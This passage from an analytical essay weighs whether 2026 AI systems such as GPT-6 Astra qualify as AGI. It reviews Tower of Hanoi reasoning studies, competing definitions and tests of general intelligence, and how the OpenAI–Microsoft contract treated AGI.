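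Lewandowski and colleagues say that training adds "programmability", meaning how easily people can find a prompt that gets the behaviour they want. This is a useful idea, but they also infer that any failure of a language model is, in principle, a failure of prompting. In the same sense, a programmable calculator's inability to play chess is a failure of programming. A prompt that makes the model succeed may have to contain the whole solution.

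### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. A short program can produce the moves for any number of disks, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a model can carry out a simple procedure over many steps.

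Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model got 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

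Performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few of the larger river-crossing puzzles in training because they are rare on the web.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake in the experiment. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, but the experiment counted every attempt at these versions as a failure.

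Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short, and at ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows at most 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early.

When Lawsen instead asked several models, in a small number of trials, to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they knew the method, but not that they could have discovered it, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

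*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse to errors that accumulate. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves of the solution for ten disks labelled in random order, which made memorised solutions useless. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected from small random errors. This explanation is plausible, though it doesn't obviously account for Apple's finding that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten.

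### A million moves without a mistake

Catching a language model's mistakes should allow it to complete long computations. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER asks a language model for one move at a time, giving it the current position and the strategy. It discards answers that look faulty and keeps asking until one answer has appeared sufficiently more often than any other.

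If a single answer is wrong once in a thousand times, the chance of getting every move right without voting is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle to about 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent.

MAKER shows that a well-organised system can be far more reliable than its parts. But people supplied the strategy and divided up the work, and an ordinary program could have found the same moves in about a second.

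Tests found the same weakness in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and reports that performance collapsed sharply on long ones. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models solved 1 per cent of the deepest problems on their own and 88 per cent when they could write and run code. *LEAD* (2026) asks models for both the next move and the position after it, to separate errors in choosing a move from errors in tracking where the disks are.

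Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so their scores don't show how far the best models of December 2026 would get without tools. That question matters less when models have tools, because a model that can run code doesn't need to write out a thousand moves.

### Four properties that "can" covers

The statement that a language model "can" solve the Tower of Hanoi could refer to four different properties:

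| Property | What it means for the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|
| What an architecture can express | Some setting of the network's numbers would produce the right moves |
| What training finds | Training actually arrives at such a setting |
| What a model executes reliably | A trained model that knows the method makes all the moves without a slip |
| What a model can work out for itself | A model that knows only the rules of the puzzle discovers a method |

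Universality proofs are almost entirely about what an architecture can express. The experiments with Gemini and Llama also tested whether the models could execute rules, but only one at a time.

Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2024) proves that even a very simple predictor can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if its training examples include all the intermediate steps. Someone has to supply those steps, however, so the predictor learns a method that person already has.

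None of these proofs shows that a model can work out a method for itself, which is what most people mean by intelligence. Evidence of that ability has to come from tasks for which nobody has supplied the solution, such as unfamiliar games and open problems. Reliable execution is poor evidence of it. MAKER made a million correct moves using a strategy that people gave it, while a person who invented that strategy would probably make a mistake in a thousand moves from memory.

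The proofs are more useful against people who claim that language models could never do something. *Towards Formalizing Skepticism of Autoregressive Language Models* points out that some of these claims sound like observations about present systems but would, if correct, establish fundamental limits that nobody has proved. Suppose a sceptic says that no transformer, however well trained, could find the best schedule for every factory in a reasonable number of steps. By Merrill and Sabharwal's result, a transformer could carry out any efficient scheduling method. The sceptic's claim therefore implies that there is no such method for people or ordinary computers either, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

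## The criteria applied to the AI systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, the company's president and the head of its main chip supplier had both announced that AGI had arrived, but neither said what would count as AGI. Researchers have proposed definitions under which AGI arrived years ago, others under which it still hasn't, and a few that don't settle the question.

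### Two announcements without a test

At Astra's launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was vaguer before the launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he expected OpenAI to cross most people's threshold for AGI somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He admitted that there hadn't been a moment that everyone recognised as AGI, although OpenAI had once imagined one.

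Brockman came closest to giving a criterion when he described a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. The interviewer asked whether this requires a model that learns continuously or whether a model that writes notes to itself is enough. Brockman considered the difference a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it important, because they think such workarounds hide the lack of a real long-term memory.

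Brockman's colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, reports that chief executive Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI. He expected an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80 per cent of the way to AGI, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing what would count as AGI. Altman also told customers that he expected Astra to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026). On a podcast, however, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

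Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. He had already declared AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The stock market did not react, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang's financial interest is a good reason not to rely on his word, but it isn't evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

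### The tests that Astra has taken

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The results were uneven, with OpenAI reporting 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These scores are shares of a benchmark's tasks or points, so we can use them to compare Astra with people only if people have tried the same tasks.

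The Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For two of the tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain through its design. How hard that is depends on what counts as an explanation, since developers can rarely explain in detail how a large neural network produced anything.

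The Society's list also includes tests for robots. In the Coffee Test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine has to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Astra has no body, so the test would measure a robot's abilities as well as the model's.

The Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Days after the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. The discovery therefore can't count as evidence that Astra is AGI, and neither can the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came from Anthropic's Claude.

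This rule is sensible, since a chess program and a translation program don't become one general system just because the same company owns both. But it depends on what counts as one system. If OpenAI put both of its models behind a single chat window, with software that sent each question to the right one, users would have a system that could do what either model can.

### The case that AGI is already here

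Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in a 2023 essay, three years before Astra, that AGI had arrived. They based the claim on the fact that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas still defends it. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so the first large language models count as general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

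Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world as well as grammar. A person who loses language through brain damage may still play chess and do mathematics, but he argues that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separate in language models, so there is no fixed limit to what people can ask a model to do.

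A system can accept any request without being able to fulfil it, however. A universal Turing machine accepts any program, and a language model of 2023 accepted any question but answered many of them badly. The model still had a kind of generality that a bare universal machine lacks, because it handled many unfamiliar requests without anyone writing a program for each. Whether that amounts to AGI depends on whether the term also implies a minimum level of skill, and for most people it does.

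Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, set a higher standard and concluded that language models had already met it. Their commentary appeared in *Nature* in February, seven months before Astra. They used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. They didn't think any single test was decisive, and they wanted to judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do, without examining their internal workings.

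Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three levels of evidence they use. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that the best models had reached the first two. Since the Riemann proof in November, AI has had a good claim to the third as well, at least in mathematics.

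Much of their case consists of removing requirements that they consider unfair:

| What general intelligence does not require | Their reason |
|---|---|
| Perfection | People have false memories and biases too, so a model's invented facts don't disqualify it |
| Mastery of every task | No individual can do everything |
| Working like a brain | The brain is only one possible design |
| Superhuman ability | People are generally intelligent without it |
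| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Goals of its own | An oracle that speaks only when someone consults it can still be intelligent |
| Fast learning | A chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed one |

Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story found the treatment of bodies inconsistent, because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do and then dismiss some of those things as a human-centred bias. They could reply that their definition covers only *cognitive* tasks, but it isn't obvious that navigating a crowded station is less cognitive than solving an equation.

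The chess example is also weaker than it looks. It shows that two people can end up equally good at chess, but most of us would still say that one of them learned faster, and Chollet would call that a difference in intelligence.

Tim Maudlin returned to the giant table of ready-made replies, which could do any task by keyboard without being intelligent. He argues that we can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and in a machine, because we know how each came about. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations. This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. But what we know about language models doesn't suggest that they are such tables, since no table that size could exist and the models have solved problems whose answers nobody had. Maudlin's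 objection is also less relevant to definitions based only on what a machine can do.

Chen and colleagues assume, as they think Turing would have, that people have general intelligence. In his comment, Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing had an exact idea of universality for computation, and doubts that Turing would have applied it to intelligence. He adds that a universal machine's imitation of another machine could be less intelligent than the original, because the imitation is usually much slower.

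Another reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable. Many people now expect much more of "AGI" than the abilities of an ordinary person.

### The case that it is not

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a weak objection to calling Astra human-level, since a system that matched Goertzel at everything he does would meet most definitions. The second is more serious but harder to check. The best evidence of machine creativity so far is in mathematical proofs, and the most famous of these came from other models.

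Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed ten tasks for AI systems. They consider success on at least eight strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. The main question about these tasks is also how high to set the standard. They range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. AI systems now do well at one of the tasks, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

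Marcus cited these tasks in his response to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* notes that Marcus had earlier helped to develop the definition based on ten human abilities, and argues that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence. That objection seems right for the hardest tasks, since hardly anyone wins a Pulitzer or a Nobel prize, let alone both. But a machine could still reach eight if only two of the tasks required prize-winning work, so the list is strict mainly because more than two do.

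Reliability is a different kind of weakness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. It estimates the task lengths at which the system succeeds 50 per cent and 80 per cent of the time. Huxiu gives figures of this kind for GPT-6: 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The task length for GPT-6 is therefore about ten times shorter at the higher success rate.

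METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of a task's length. Such a curve through GPT-6's two figures reaches 99 per cent success only for tasks of about 20 seconds. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests why a model that can do a day's work might still be a poor choice to run a business unattended. Huxiu describes an AI system that managed a small shop in San Francisco, where it fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. People also fail at long tasks and run shops badly, so we would need their success rates to know how far behind AI systems are.

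The specialists quoted in *Information Age*, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, were sceptical for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and expects it to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but Chen and colleagues require a system to perform only *almost* all cognitive tasks, so a few such failures wouldn't change their verdict.

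Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to both of OpenAI's definitions. She argues that what counts as "economically valuable work" in the charter's definition depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at which tasks and with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, since there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a better reason for withholding judgement than for denying that Astra is AGI.

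Huxiu's essay makes a similar unsupported inference when it takes the disagreement itself as proof that AGI hasn't arrived. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but that doesn't show that viruses aren't alive.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each criterion to the best evidence available in December 2026. Several rows rely on models older than Astra because nobody has published newer results.

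| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-completeness | Met, but untrained networks can meet it too | Proofs about language models that run in a loop with unlimited memory | Whether being able to run any program is intelligence |
| Turing's imitation game | Met in five-minute chats | Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games | The length of the chat and the skill of the interrogator |
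| Open-ended use of language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met by 2023 | Models did things that nobody had directly trained them to do | Whether AGI requires a minimum level of skill |
| Almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Met, in their judgement | Conversation, olympiad medals and PhD-level problems | Whether a body, goals and fast learning matter |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No verdict | The scale has no pass mark, and nobody can compute a score | The choice of reference machine |
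| Adapting with too little knowledge and time (Wang) | Disputed | Models adapt by taking notes, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't limit their thinking time | Whether taking notes counts as learning |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Met in new games, though ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI | Astra usually needed fewer actions than people | Whether training counts as experience |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met when last scored | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Whether notes count as memory, and how much one zero matters |
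| Google DeepMind's ten cognitive abilities | Uneven | According to Huxiu, models beat most people at mathematics but lag in learning from new experience and reading social situations | Whether every ability has to reach the human level |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Undecided | Mixed scores on workplace tasks, and no agreed list of work | Which work counts, and how much is "most" |
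| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Probably not met | Models formalise proofs well, but the list also demands prize-calibre books | Whether AGI has to match the very best people |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (LeCun and colleagues) | Not met | It includes every physical task that people can do | Whether physical tasks belong in the definition |
| Understanding (Searle) | No test can decide | Searle assumes perfect performance from the start | Whether running a program can be enough for understanding |

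Better models will change some of these verdicts. A system that wrote acclaimed novels would make progress on Marcus and Brundage's list, and capable robots would help with LeCun's criterion. But no improvement in performance can settle whether the text a model learned from counts as experience, or whether a notebook counts as memory. People have to decide those questions, and they can do so without waiting for better models.

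### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, and its total commitment reached $13 billion. In return it got a share of OpenAI's revenue and a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's models. Huxiu estimates that Microsoft took in about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, mostly by selling computing power.

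OpenAI insisted on an exception. If its board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology. OpenAI's mission was to build AGI for the benefit of all humanity, and the clause was supposed to prevent one company from owning it. The word came from the charter, but according to Huxiu the contract never spelled out what AGI was. The two companies changed the terms several times:

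| Date | Role of AGI in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Original clause | A declaration by OpenAI's board ends Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023 | A second trigger ends Microsoft's exclusive rights once a system can generate profits of around $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts has to confirm any declaration |
| February 2026 | A joint statement says that the definition and the process for determining AGI remain the same |
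| April 2026 | AGI no longer triggers anything: the licence runs to 2032 and the revenue share to 2030 |

The original clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. A vague definition was therefore risky for both, especially for Microsoft, since OpenAI's board made the decision. The profit trigger shifted the dispute from intelligence to accounting. The panel made the decision more independent, but its members would still have had to work out what "most economically valuable work" means. Fixed dates avoid the need to interpret the definition.

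When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can now use without consequences. Before April, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft would have had strong reasons to contest it.
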